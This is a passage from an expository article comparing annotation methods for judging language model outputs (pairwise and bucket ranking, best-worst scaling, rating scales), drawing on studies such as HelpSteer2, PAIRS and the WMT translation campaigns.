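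The time an annotator spends reading the prompt is a reason to show more outputs at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, had people choose the best of four outputs to spread that reading time over more outputs. One of its example tasks is to summarise an article of up to 1,000 words in 100 words. With two summaries, an annotator reads up to 1,200 words for one comparison. With four, the annotator reads up to 1,400 words, and choosing the best gives three comparisons, one with each of the other summaries. A strict ranking of the four would give comparisons for all six pairs.

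The best argument for strict ranking is that it gives many pairwise comparisons from one reading of the outputs, and this applies to model judges too. *Are You Sure?* (2024) prompts a language model to rank all seven responses from best to worst, which gives 21 pairs. Bucket ranking shares this advantage, and differs mainly in how it treats outputs that seem equally good.

### Small differences

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) left out an "equally good" option to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look for minor differences. Annotators first rated two responses separately on five-point scales, then had to prefer one of them unless neither was valid. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still showed what the researchers call a consistent preference. Ratings alone would have recorded all of these pairs as ties.

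The figure probably overstates how many real differences the forced choice uncovered. Each pair had three to five annotators, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. If three annotators each chose at random which output was "slightly better", all three would agree a quarter of the time. With five, at least three would always agree, so the pair would always appear to have a winner.

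The same project did not let annotators record ties, but some pairs came out tied anyway. In 22% of the samples, the annotators' choices averaged about zero, and the researchers excluded those pairs from training as possible noise. Collecting several forced choices per pair can therefore separate close calls from clear ones, but it requires paying several annotators to learn what one might have reported by marking a tie.

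*Llama 2* shows more clearly how little the closest choices contribute. Annotators had to choose a response, but could mark it as only "negligibly better" or say they were unsure. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice in 80.7% of the "significantly better" cases, 67.5% of the "better" cases, 60.9% of the "slightly better" cases and 54.7% of the "negligibly better or unsure" cases, when guessing would give 50%.

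Low accuracy doesn't prove that these choices were guesses, since the model may have missed differences that people could see. But the report notes that annotators agreed less on similar responses, and that accuracy on distinct responses matters most for improving the chat model. If so, a bucket ranking that leaves near-equal outputs tied loses little information useful for training.

Noise matters less when the aim is only to compare two models over many prompts. *Command A* counts a tie as half a win and uses 800 samples in a full evaluation. If annotators had to guess on 200 samples they would otherwise call ties, each model would win 100 of them on average, the same credit it would get from the ties. The guessing would typically move the win rate by less than one percentage point.

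That calculation assumes that guesses favour neither side. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators found the second response slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first slightly better in 14.8%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but annotators may also favour the response they read last. The Command A project shuffles the order of the responses, which keeps any such bias from consistently helping one model.

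### Too many pairs

Comparing every pair takes many more judgments as the number of outputs grows. Each of k outputs can be paired with k − 1 others, and multiplying k by k − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling the number of outputs roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Sorting avoids many of these comparisons, as it did for the six outputs counted earlier. Merge sort, for example, splits the outputs into halves, sorts each half and merges them by repeatedly comparing the best remaining output from each. Sorting works only if preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

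Suppose it has sorted A to F into two halves, A, B, C and D, E, F. If A beats D, then A must also beat E and F, so nobody needs to compare those pairs. For the full order used earlier (A, D, E, B, F, C), the merge takes five comparisons and sorting the halves can take as few as four, for a total of 9 instead of 15. The savings are larger for larger sets:

| Outputs | All pairs | Most comparisons merge sort needs |
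|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 28 | 17 |
| 16 | 120 | 49 |
| 32 | 496 | 129 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 321 |

In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built their PAIRS search method on merge sort, with a language model making the comparisons. In a test on sets of 16 summaries, the simple version typically needed only about 30% as many comparisons as Elo ratings to match human judgements equally well. Sorting can therefore save a model judge a lot of work, but this result doesn't show how much time it would save a person, who may have to reread long answers each time they come up.

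For very large sets, PAIRS sorts a sample of outputs and then finds where each remaining output falls among them. With 100 sorted outputs, this takes at most seven comparisons per remaining output. Several outputs may land in the same gap between sorted outputs, and PAIRS does not determine which of them is better. Each gap therefore works like a rank slot, and the pairwise comparisons produce something close to a bucket ranking.

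### Circular preferences

Sorting assumes that preferences are transitive, but real preferences can be circular. An annotator might prefer summary X to Y because X is more accurate, Y to Z because Y is shorter, and Z to X because Z is better written. A group can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent. If three annotators rank the summaries X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, then two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

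The Bradley-Terry model can't represent such a loop, because it gives each output a single strength, and three numbers can't each be larger than the next all the way round. Merge sort can miss the loop, because it might find that Y beats Z and X beats Y, then stop with the order X, Y, Z without comparing X and Z. Comparing all the pairs at least reveals the loop, which is why the Cheems project could merge its loops into ties.

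A strict ranking from one annotator can't contain a loop, such as preferring summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the annotator must put the outputs in a single order. This may help the annotator settle on an overall judgement, or it may only hide the conflict. Bucket ranking also forces a consistent order, but an annotator who can't decide between the three summaries can leave them all in one bucket.

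Liu and colleagues found that model judges are not fully transitive either, so a second version of PAIRS tracks several possible orders during the merge. It scores each order by multiplying the judge's probabilities for neighbouring outputs, and drops alternatives when the judge is confident. When GPT-3.5-turbo judged the coherence of summaries, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.35 to 0.42 on one dataset. With GPT-4-turbo the correlation stayed at 0.53, which the researchers attribute to that model's more transitive judgements. The extra search requires more comparisons, so sorting saves fewer comparisons when the judge is inconsistent.

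### Choosing prompts on which models differ

A project can try to avoid prompts that produce ties rather than let annotators record them. Boubdir and colleagues had two models answer every prompt and used the probabilities the models assigned to their own words to estimate how different the answers were. Annotators could then start with the prompts whose answers differed most.

The widely quoted 54% reduction in ties is the best result rather than a typical one. It came from comparing two sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model. The top 20% of prompts, ranked by a measure of difference, produced 54.64% fewer ties than a random selection. The same measure reduced ties by 22.36% for two sizes of another model, Dolly. When Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly, it increased ties by 1.4%, although a second measure reduced them by 9.85%. Models from different families tied less often to begin with, so there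 were fewer ties to remove.

Selecting prompts this way also exaggerates the gap between two models that answer most everyday questions equally well, because the test contains only the prompts on which their answers differ most. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge this bias and recommend their method for deciding what to annotate first, not for excluding prompts. A developer choosing between two versions of a model may accept the bias, but one who wants to know how often users would notice a difference also needs to include the prompts that produce ties.

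### When both outputs are bad

Like a strict ranking, a pairwise comparison can't show that both outputs are bad. The problem is common in safety work. In 35% of the safety data for *Llama 2*, both responses were unsafe. Meta knew this because it had collected safety labels as well as preferences.

A tie option doesn't show whether the tied responses are good or bad. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), for example, uses the label "Equal" for both cases. Some projects therefore add a separate option for two bad responses. *RESEARCHQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lets experts comparing answers to research questions choose the left answer, the right answer, "Tie" or "Both bad". With "Both bad", experts can record one absolute judgement, much as they could with a single named bucket.

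The missing information may not matter much for training, but it matters more for evaluation. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from well-labelled comparisons when every answer is wrong, because one may be less wrong than another.

Even projects that let annotators mark both responses as bad don't always keep that information. Boubdir and colleagues counted "both good" and "both bad" as ties. Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed a pair from HelpSteer3-Preference if even one annotator chose "Neither response is valid", so the finished dataset can't show how often both models failed.

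## The case for best-worst scaling

To rank four outputs strictly, an annotator has to order the middle two, which is often hard and may not matter much. With best-worst scaling, the annotator skips that comparison and picks only the best and worst outputs.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) credits the method to Jordan Louviere, who developed it in 1991 from earlier work in mathematical psychology by Anthony Marley and Duncan Luce. Market researchers often call it MaxDiff. Language researchers later adopted it, mostly to score words and short texts.

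### Buckets of one, two and one

In the earlier example with A, B, C and D, the annotator picked A as the best and C as the worst, which left only B and D unordered. In bucket-order notation, this answer is A|B,D|C. Every best-worst answer on four outputs has this shape, so the method amounts to bucket ranking with three rank slots that must hold one, two and one outputs. B and D share a slot only because the annotator never had to compare them, so an analyst should treat their comparison as missing rather than as a tie.

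A best-worst answer leaves more pairs unordered as the set grows. The best of n outputs beats n − 1 others and the worst loses to n − 1 others. Both counts include the pair of best and worst, so the answer orders 2n − 3 pairs, which is all 3 for three outputs, 5 of 6 for four, 9 of 15 for six and 15 of 36 for nine. Sorting A to F into good, acceptable and bad ordered 11 pairs, slightly more than the 9 from a best-worst answer on the same outputs, but it took six placements instead of two choices.

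### Building the sets and scoring the items

A single answer places one item at the top, one at the bottom and the rest in between. Projects show each item several times, alongside different items, to get finer scores.

In *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017) used a typical design to measure how much anger, fear, joy or sadness the writers of 7,097 tweets felt. For N tweets about one emotion, they drew 2N random sets of four so that every tweet appeared in eight sets and no two tweets appeared together more than once. Each tweet therefore appeared with 24 others. Three annotators judged each set, so each tweet received 24 judgements.

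Each tweet has to appear with different tweets from set to set, because a mildly angry tweet looks angrier beside three calm ones than beside three furious ones. Over eight random sets, most tweets will appear with some calm tweets and some furious ones.

The usual score is a simple count:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

It runs from −1, for an item that annotators always chose as the worst, to 1, for an item they always chose as the best. Suppose an annotator who would rank the six answers about the sea A, D, E, B, F, C judges these three sets:

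| Set | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | C |
| C, D, E, F | D | C |
| A, B, E, F | A | F |

Each output appears twice. A was best both times, so its score is 2/2 = 1. D was best once and scores 0.5. B and E score 0, F scores −0.5 and C scores −1. The six choices recover the annotator's order for 14 of the 15 pairs and miss only the preference for E over B. But the annotator had to read every output twice.

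The gap between A and D also depends on a choice that may have been arbitrary. If the two seemed equally good, the annotator could just as easily have picked D in the first set, and D would then have scored 1 and A 0.5.

The count gives an item the same credit for beating a strong item as for beating a weak one. In *When is best-worst best?*, Hollis and Westbury (2018) tried five scoring methods, including a version of Elo, which takes the strength of the competing items into account. The differences between methods were negligible in their data, where each item had been compared with a great many others.

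### Reliability on words and phrases

Kiritchenko and Mohammad provide the main evidence that best-worst scaling beats ratings. They asked crowd workers how positive or negative N = 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty workers rated each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. For the best-worst version, ten workers judged each of 2N sets of four terms. Both versions produced 20N annotations, or about 64,000.

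Nobody knows exactly how positive a word is, so the researchers measured split-half reliability instead of accuracy. They randomly split the annotations in half, calculated scores for all the terms from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that both halves put the terms in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The researchers averaged the correlation over 100 random splits.

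Best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for ratings, and the gap was wider with fewer annotations. Most relevant to cost, 3N best-worst annotations (two judgements on each of 1.5N sets) were as reliable as ten ratings per term.

Best-worst scaling used 70% fewer annotations, but each one took more work. A rating requires reading one term and making one choice, while a best-worst judgement requires reading four terms and making two choices. The 3N best-worst annotations therefore took 12N readings and 6N choices, compared with 10N of each for the ratings. The extra reading takes almost no time when the terms are single words, but with 500-word answers, annotators would have 20% more to read. Kiritchenko and Mohammad controlled for the number of annotations but did not measure the mental effort each one took.

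Split-half reliability shows whether a method gives the same result twice, but a method can be consistently wrong. In this experiment, both halves used the same sets of four words, so a word that happened to land among very positive words would score too low in both, and the correlation would not reveal the error.

The difference between the methods was largest for complicated phrases. On 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. If this pattern continued, the advantage of best-worst scaling would be even larger on whole outputs, but longer texts are harder for best-worst scaling too. On tweets, with three judgements per set, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez found reliabilities between 0.78 for anger and 0.88 for joy. They didn't collect ratings of the same tweets, so we can't tell from their results whether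 the advantage persists on longer texts.

With enough annotators, the choice of method affects the final order less. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 with 3N annotations and 0.93 with 20N. In *Best-Worst Scaling Improves Measurement of First Impressions* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2019), best-worst scores and ratings of faces correlated almost perfectly at the group level.

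### Where ratings catch up

Hollis and Westbury collected best-worst judgements on 1,040 words for four properties: how pleasant the word is, how emotionally arousing it is, how concrete it is, and how early in life people learn it. They compared the results with published scores from projects that had used rating scales for the first three properties and had asked people to estimate an age for the last. To decide which scores were better, they tested how well each set predicted how long people take to recognise a string of letters as a word.

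Best-worst scaling usually predicted recognition times better than ratings did for the same number of judgements. For age of learning, its scores accounted for 43.56% of the variation in recognition times, against 34.86% for the estimated ages. The exception was pleasantness, for which best-worst scaling predicted better with one, two or four judgements per word, the methods were level at eight, and ratings predicted better at 16. Counting judgements again favours best-worst scaling, because each of its judgements covers four words. With 16 best-worst judgements per word, participants had seen every word 64 times, but 16 ratings per word still predicted recognition times better.

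The results for arousal suggest that the two methods can measure different things. Adding more best-worst judgements improved the predictions, but adding more ratings did not. Hollis and Westbury's preferred explanation is that "arousing" has several senses, and that people who see four words together settle on a sense that fits all four. If that is right, bucket ranking should have the same benefit, because the annotator also sees the outputs together.

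They also warn that a biased method could be better at predicting recognition times. For example, their best-worst scores for age of learning correlated more strongly with word length than the estimated ages did, and longer words take longer to recognise. When they checked both sets of scores against records of when children know the words, neither was reliably better.

### Four summaries of one article

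*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) is the study closest to judging several outputs for one prompt. Four models each summarised 100 news articles from each of two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Crowd workers either rated each summary from 1 to 5 for factual consistency or picked the most and least consistent of the four. In both versions, the same worker judged all four summaries of an article.

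The researchers also tried a ten-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers rated the gap between best and worst on a three-point scale. They measured agreement on individual summaries with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They used split-half reliability to measure how consistently each method ranked the four models.

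| Method | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point rating | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Best-worst scaling was far more reliable than ratings on CNN/DailyMail and about as reliable on XSum. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how similar the summaries were. On CNN/DailyMail, the models' average ratings ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02, and workers gave many summaries a 4 or 5. On XSum, the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43, so a rating scale was enough to tell the models apart.

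This is good evidence against leaving similar outputs in one bucket. The two halves of the CNN/DailyMail data would not have ranked the models so consistently if the forced choices had all been guesses, so the workers could see some real differences that their ratings did not show. Annotators sorting the same summaries into good, acceptable and bad would probably have put most of them in "good", just as the raters gave them 4s and 5s. Three buckets are coarser than the five-point scale, and the ten-point scale did better than the five-point one on every measure. A project that needs to separate such outputs should have annotators rank the outputs within each bucket.

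The evidence is weaker for using best-worst scaling to collect training data. An alpha of 0.16 means that workers often disagreed about which summary of a particular article was best or worst. Much of that noise cancels out over 100 articles, so the project can still rank the models, but a reward model learns from the individual choices. The split-half figures also compare only four models at a time, so a small change in one model's score can change them a lot.

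Recording the gap between the best and worst summaries nearly doubled alpha on CNN/DailyMail. Without that gap, best-worst scaling sorts four summaries into one best, two middle and one worst, whether they are almost equal or far apart. Named buckets do show a large gap when one summary is good and another is bad.

Other studies of outputs from several systems are less helpful. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019), raters in the "best-worst scaling" condition put all the responses in order, so they were producing a strict ranking. Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, tested ratings, pairwise comparison and best-worst scaling on synthetic speech. They concluded that the three were broadly equally valid, but their listeners seemed to like best-worst scaling less.

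### The price of repetition

In *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) had four trained linguists judge 107 sentences from messages in which employees praised a colleague. The linguists looked for implicit bias, such as calling someone a great engineer "for a woman". They first labelled each sentence with the types of bias it contained, then used best-worst scaling to measure how strong the bias was.

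Labelling took 25 seconds per sentence on average, or about 45 minutes in all. Best-worst scaling took about 60 seconds per set and 3.5 hours in all, roughly 4.5 times as long, mostly because each sentence appeared in many sets. Comparing a set of four sentences took less time than labelling four sentences separately (100 seconds), but the two tasks asked for different information, and the linguists already knew the sentences when they compared them. A project that shows each output only once would avoid most of the extra time but lose the fine scores that repetition provides.

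*Baby Bear* tries to make best-worst scaling work for large collections by turning it into a kind of bucket ranking. An annotator picks the best and worst of four random items, which become markers. Each new set contains the two markers and two other items. The answers place every other item above the upper marker, between the markers or below the lower one, which produces three ordered buckets. The procedure then repeats inside each bucket, giving 9 buckets after two rounds and 27 after three. The buckets are rank slots, since only the markers define them.

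In a test on product reviews, the resulting order broadly followed the reviewers' own star ratings. But each round requires annotators to judge the whole collection again, so the team looked for a method that took less work. They concluded that a slider, on which annotators rated one review at a time, gave similar results far more efficiently. They used the iterated best-worst results as the standard for that comparison, so it could show that the slider came close, but not that it was more accurate.

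The team also compared two ways of collecting best-worst answers. Annotators who ticked the best and worst reviews in two columns gave results closer to the star ratings than those who dragged four reviews along a vertical line. Bucket ranking tools also rely on dragging, so testing the interface before annotation starts could be useful.

### Language models as annotators

One of the main objections to overlapping sets is that rereading the same items tires annotators, but this does not apply to a model judge. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo to judge emotion in tweets, using the same sets of four that Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez had used to score them with human annotators.

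The model's best-worst scores had an average correlation of 0.78 with the human scores. When the model rated tweets instead, the correlation was 0.62 for one tweet at a time and 0.66 for four together, using the best scale the researchers tried in each case. Seeing several texts together therefore explains only a small part of the advantage of best-worst scaling. Pairwise comparison reached 0.77, but it was used on only 200 tweets per emotion, and those took about six times as many judgements as best-worst scaling used for the full collection.

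Best-worst scaling also removed the need to design a scale. When the same model rated single tweets from 0 to 1 without descriptions of the levels, its ratings correlated with the human scores at only 0.15. Named buckets also need definitions, so best-worst scaling has the same practical advantage over them.

The comparison still favoured best-worst scaling in two ways. The model saw each tweet in eight sets but rated it only once, and the human scores themselves came from best-worst scaling. To test the effect of the second, Bagdon and colleagues used 1,250 news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100 for six emotions. When the model judged one emotion at a time, each method did better on three emotions. When it judged all six at once, as the human annotators had, ratings did better on five. They concluded that a model reproduces human scores better when it uses the method that produced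 them. They still recommend best-worst scaling for new data, partly because of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results with people.

In *Training-Free Text Emotion Tagging via LLM-Based Best-Worst Scaling*, Christ and Amiriparian (2026) had a model read one Reddit post at a time and pick the most and least likely emotions from small sets of labels, rather than compare texts. This is closer in form to comparing several outputs for one prompt, since all the candidates belong to the same text. But there were 28 labels, and the model answered 24 questions about each post.

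They compared the usual best-minus-worst count with a scoring method of their own. Their method simulates annotators who move from label to label, always towards one the model judged more likely, and may stop at any point. A label's score is the share of simulated annotators who select it. With the largest model they tested, the two methods were about equally good at ranking the labels people had chosen above the others (0.82 for the count and 0.81 for the simulation, where guessing would score 0.5).

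The methods differed much more in how well their scores matched the chance that a person would choose the label. The average error was 0.44 for the count and 0.06 for the simulation. A label that usually ranks in the middle of its set gets a middling count, even if it doesn't fit the post at all. The count therefore ordered the labels well but estimated poorly which ones applied. Reward models that learn only from comparisons have a similar limitation.

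With two smaller models, asking about each label separately produced a better ordering than Christ and Amiriparian's method. It produced a worse ordering only with the largest model.

### Two best outputs, or none

The fixed slots work when one output is clearly the best and another clearly the worst. Four outputs can be ordered in 75 ways if ties are allowed. In 36 of them, one output is the sole best and another the sole worst, so a best-worst answer records nothing false. In the other 39, at least two outputs tie for best or for worst, and the annotator has to choose among them arbitrarily. If all four are equal, the answer records five preferences that the annotator doesn't have.

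Supporters of best-worst scaling can reasonably argue that arbitrary choices between equal items matter less when many people judge many sets. The choices will go both ways, so the items end up with similar scores, and the disagreement helps show how close two items are. This doesn't work with one annotator and one set, because there are no other judgments to cancel out the arbitrary choice.

Even with many annotators, this is an inefficient way to learn that items are equal. In a larger collection of praise messages, Glenn and colleagues found signs of bias in only 452 of 4,224 sentences. Most random sets of four would have contained at most one biased sentence, so annotators would have had to pick at least one of the two extremes arbitrarily. The researchers therefore removed the sentences without signs of bias before using best-worst scaling. Annotators would face the same problem with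 four correct answers to an easy question.

Best-worst scaling also can't show whether the best output is good enough. *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling* (2021), a marketing paper, gives the example of a firm that scores several slogans and still doesn't know whether any of them is acceptable. Converting the scores to a familiar scale doesn't solve this. For *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of excessive praise by language models, annotators judged the intensity of praise in 718 sets of four sentences. The researchers then mapped the scores onto a scale from 1 to 7 to compare them with a model's ratings. A high converted score means that a sentence's praise was intense compared with the others in the collection, so the same sentence would score lower in a collection of more extravagant praise.

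An absolute question can fill the gap. Orme (2018), in *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, recommends "anchored" best-worst scaling when scores need a threshold, such as whether a customer would buy the product. In a common version, the annotator also says whether all, some or none of the items in the set pass the threshold. Orme works for Sawtooth Software, which sells tools for the method, but here he concedes a weakness in it. For language model outputs, the extra question would show when all four were bad. If the answer was "some", we still wouldn't know whether the two middle outputs passed. Named buckets would record that directly.

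### One set per prompt

Most of the evidence for best-worst scaling comes from large collections in which every item appears in several sets. The usual design doesn't work with only a few outputs. If an item appears in eight sets of four and never shares more than one set with any other item, those sets must include 24 other items, so the collection needs at least 25. With six outputs, any two sets of four share at least two outputs, so a second set always repeats a pair. With four outputs, only one set is possible.

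One annotator's answer on that set gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1. Asking more annotators about the same four outputs produces finer scores and can show how often people prefer A to B. The scores still can't place A on a scale shared with outputs for other prompts, because no set contains outputs for more than one prompt.

Some projects could mix outputs from different prompts. Annotators can reasonably say which of four unrelated sentences contains the most intense praise, and they could probably say which of four instructions is the most dangerous. It makes less sense to ask whether an explanation of why the sea is salty is better than a poem. Best-worst scaling for overall quality therefore usually has to stay within one prompt, and for that use the results of Tang and colleagues are more relevant than the results on words.

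Their results support asking annotators to separate similar outputs, and a project can also do this after sorting outputs into buckets. In A,D|B,E,F|C, an annotator who picks the best and worst of B, E and F has ranked all three. In a bucket of four, the same two choices leave the middle pair unordered. The bucket names still show whether the outputs were good, and the annotator can skip the choice when the outputs in a bucket seem equal.

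## The case for rating each output separately

Rating requires only one output, whereas ranking and best-worst scaling both require a set to compare. Suppose a developer wants to add a new output, G, to the six answers about the sea. An annotator who ranked A to F has to compare G with some of them to place it. With ratings, the annotator only has to read and score G, and the other six scores stay the same.

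Rating each output separately saves more judgments as the number of models grows. With 20 models, comparing every pair takes 190 judgments per prompt, while rating each output takes 20. A rating can also have a meaning that doesn't depend on the other outputs in the set. If 4 out of 5 means "correct, with minor faults", a developer can average a model's scores over thousands of prompts and see whether it usually reaches that standard. Named buckets also have this advantage, unlike rank slots, which only show an output's position within its set.

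### Ten years of ranking at WMT

Machine translation researchers have tried both rating and ranking on a large scale. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly campaign in which people judge how systems from many teams translate the same texts. According to an overview from WMT (2016), the first campaigns used rating scales for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency. WMT introduced ranking in 2007 and used it until 2016. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) reports that a 2007 study found that annotators who gave scores took longer and agreed less than those who ranked.

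*Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) describes the last campaign to use ranking as its official method. Annotators saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and up to five outputs, which they ranked from 1 to 5 with ties allowed. This is bucket ranking with five rank slots. The organisers split each ranking of five outputs into ten pairs and recorded only whether one output was better than, worse than or equal to the other.

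They measured agreement on these pairs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The averages over all language pairs were:

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 0.330 | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.405 | 0.357 |
| One annotator, judging twice | 0.407 | 0.479 | 0.522 | 0.595 | 0.529 |

If "better", "worse" and "equal" were equally common, a kappa of 0.357 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 57% of pairs, compared with 33% by chance. Kappa for translation from Czech into English fell from 0.458 to 0.244 in one year. Bojar and colleagues consider this drop plausible because the campaign had more annotators and included several Czech systems of very similar quality.

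### The switch to scores

In 2016 WMT also tried "direct assessment". Crowd workers saw one translation beside the human reference and rated how well it expressed the same meaning, on a continuous scale recorded as 0 to 100. Bojar and colleagues hoped a simpler task would help with the poor agreement. Workers no longer had to know the source language, and the organisers could drop the 30-word limit on sentences.

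The organisers also wanted to remove a bias in ranking. There were up to 20 systems, but the screen had room for only five, so a mediocre system could look good because it happened to appear next to poor ones. Rating each translation alone prevents this.

The trial could not show that agreement improved, because kappa, the usual measure of agreement, needs a few discrete answers and doesn't work on a 100-point scale. The organisers tested the workers instead. They hid damaged copies of some translations, made by replacing a run of words with a random phrase, and kept only workers who reliably scored the damaged copies lower. Of the 1,307 people who rated adequacy, 735 passed, and the organisers discarded about half of the 341,520 adequacy ratings. Almost all of those who passed were also consistent when they rated the same translation twice.

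Across the language pairs, the correlation between the average scores and the official ranking results ranged from 0.92 to 0.997. This is impressive, because crowd workers gave the scores while researchers did the ranking. But each correlation covers only 6 to 12 systems, and one very weak system can raise it a lot. In the Czech-to-English comparison, which had the highest correlation, one of the six systems scored far below the others.

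WMT made direct assessment its standard method in 2017. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say WMT switched because the new system rankings closely matched the old ones and the scores also measured absolute quality. Neither reason shows that individual judgements had become more reliable.

By 2025 the method had changed again, although annotators still judged one translation at a time. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), they marked each error as minor or major before giving a score from 0 to 100. Rating every system was still too expensive, so the organisers used automatic scores to help choose which ones humans would evaluate, typically 18 per language pair (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025).

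WMT (2026) announced a "contrastive" human evaluation for 2026 that would cover every system except broken ones. In the instructions for a related task, WMT calls the protocol Contrastive Error Span Annotation (cESA). The plan returns to showing translations side by side but keeps the scores.

### Strict raters and drifting scales

Two annotators can have the same opinion of an output and give it different scores. If a strict annotator scores three outputs 20, 30 and 40 and a lenient one scores them 70, 80 and 90, they agree about the order. But if the strict annotator rates only model X and the lenient one rates only model Y, Y will look far better even if its outputs are no better.

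In 2016, WMT corrected for this by standardising the scores, subtracting each worker's average and dividing by the worker's standard deviation. Both annotators' scores then become −1, 0 and 1. This works if everyone rates a similar mix of outputs, but if the lenient annotator received better ones, it removes a real difference. It also gives up much of what made scores attractive, because a standardised score gives no idea of how good the translations were. The best German-to-English system in 2016 had a raw average of 75.8 and a standardised average of 0.204.

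An annotator's own scale can also drift. An annotator may be generous to a mediocre answer after reading 20 poor ones, or may notice a type of error only halfway through the job. Standardising doesn't correct this, because it uses one average for the whole job. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out that common annotation tools make the problem worse by not letting annotators return to earlier screens and change their scores.

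Averaging ratings from a scale with few levels can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose an annotator's real opinion of a story is a number between 0 and 5, which the annotator rounds up to a rating from 1 to 5. The annotator values model X's two stories at 2.1 each, and model Y's at 1.9 and 2.9. Y is better on average, by 2.4 to 2.1. After rounding, X gets two 3s and Y gets a 2 and a 3, so X has the higher average rating, by 3 to 2.5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that average ratings can reverse a preference this way when two models are close, and they recommend continuous scales. Averaging bucket numbers can cause the same reversal.

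How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Baby Bear*, which used iterated best-worst scaling as a standard for its slider, also compared the slider with a seven-point scale and a blank line that raters clicked on. Ten crowd workers per scale rated each of 100 product reviews. Agreement, measured with a statistic that equals 1 when everyone gives a review the same score, was 0.74 for both the seven-point scale and the slider, and 0.64 for the blank line. Ratings from the seven-point scale and the slider also matched the reviewers' own stars equally well, with a correlation of 0.881.

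Using seven levels therefore caused no noticeable loss on this task. Rating positive and negative feelings on separate scales made the seven-point ratings less reliable (0.60). But product reviews usually make the writer's feelings plain, so simple scales may work better for them than for judging answer quality.

### Stories by GPT-3

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested ratings on four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Ninety crowd workers each received five prompts and, for each prompt, one story from every model and one by a human writer. They rated the stories from 1 to 5. They also compared pairs of writers, estimating the percentage chance that one was better than the other.

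The researchers expected five results. Each model should beat the next smaller one, which gives three, and the human should beat the smallest model. The human and the largest model should come out level, because earlier research had found that people couldn't tell their texts apart. The chance estimates matched all five expectations and the ratings matched only two:

| Comparison | Expected | Difference in average rating | Estimated chance that the first is better |
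|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model and human | Human better | −0.822 | 42.0% |
| Second smallest and smallest | First better | 0.644 | 68.8% |
| Second largest and second smallest | First better | 0.322 (not significant) | 63.0% |
| Largest and second largest | First better | 0.244 (not significant) | 57.5% |
| Human and largest model | Level | −0.389 | 54.4% (not significant) |

The ratings never put a smaller model ahead of a larger one. In two of the three failures, the difference was in the expected direction but too small to be statistically significant. In the third, raters preferred the largest model's stories to the human's, and people may prefer one writer's stories even when they can't tell who wrote them.

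The count also depends on an unusually lenient 10% significance threshold. At the more common 5%, the ratings no longer show a significant preference for the largest model over the human, so they match three expectations. The chance estimates no longer show a significant preference for the human over the smallest model, and they match four. The ratings still do worse, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline result.

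The experiment is not evidence for ranking either. The workers who estimated chances judged writers after reading a sample of their work, and nobody ranked the stories for a prompt. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also criticise pairwise comparison of outputs, because a model could win most comparisons and still be a worse choice if it sometimes fails disastrously.

Their analysis does suggest how to make ratings more comparable. Annotators need to agree on what the top and bottom of the scale look like, so a project can show them all a perfect example and a terrible one. This is feasible for translation but much harder for stories, which can be excellent in many different ways.

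### Scoring several outputs side by side

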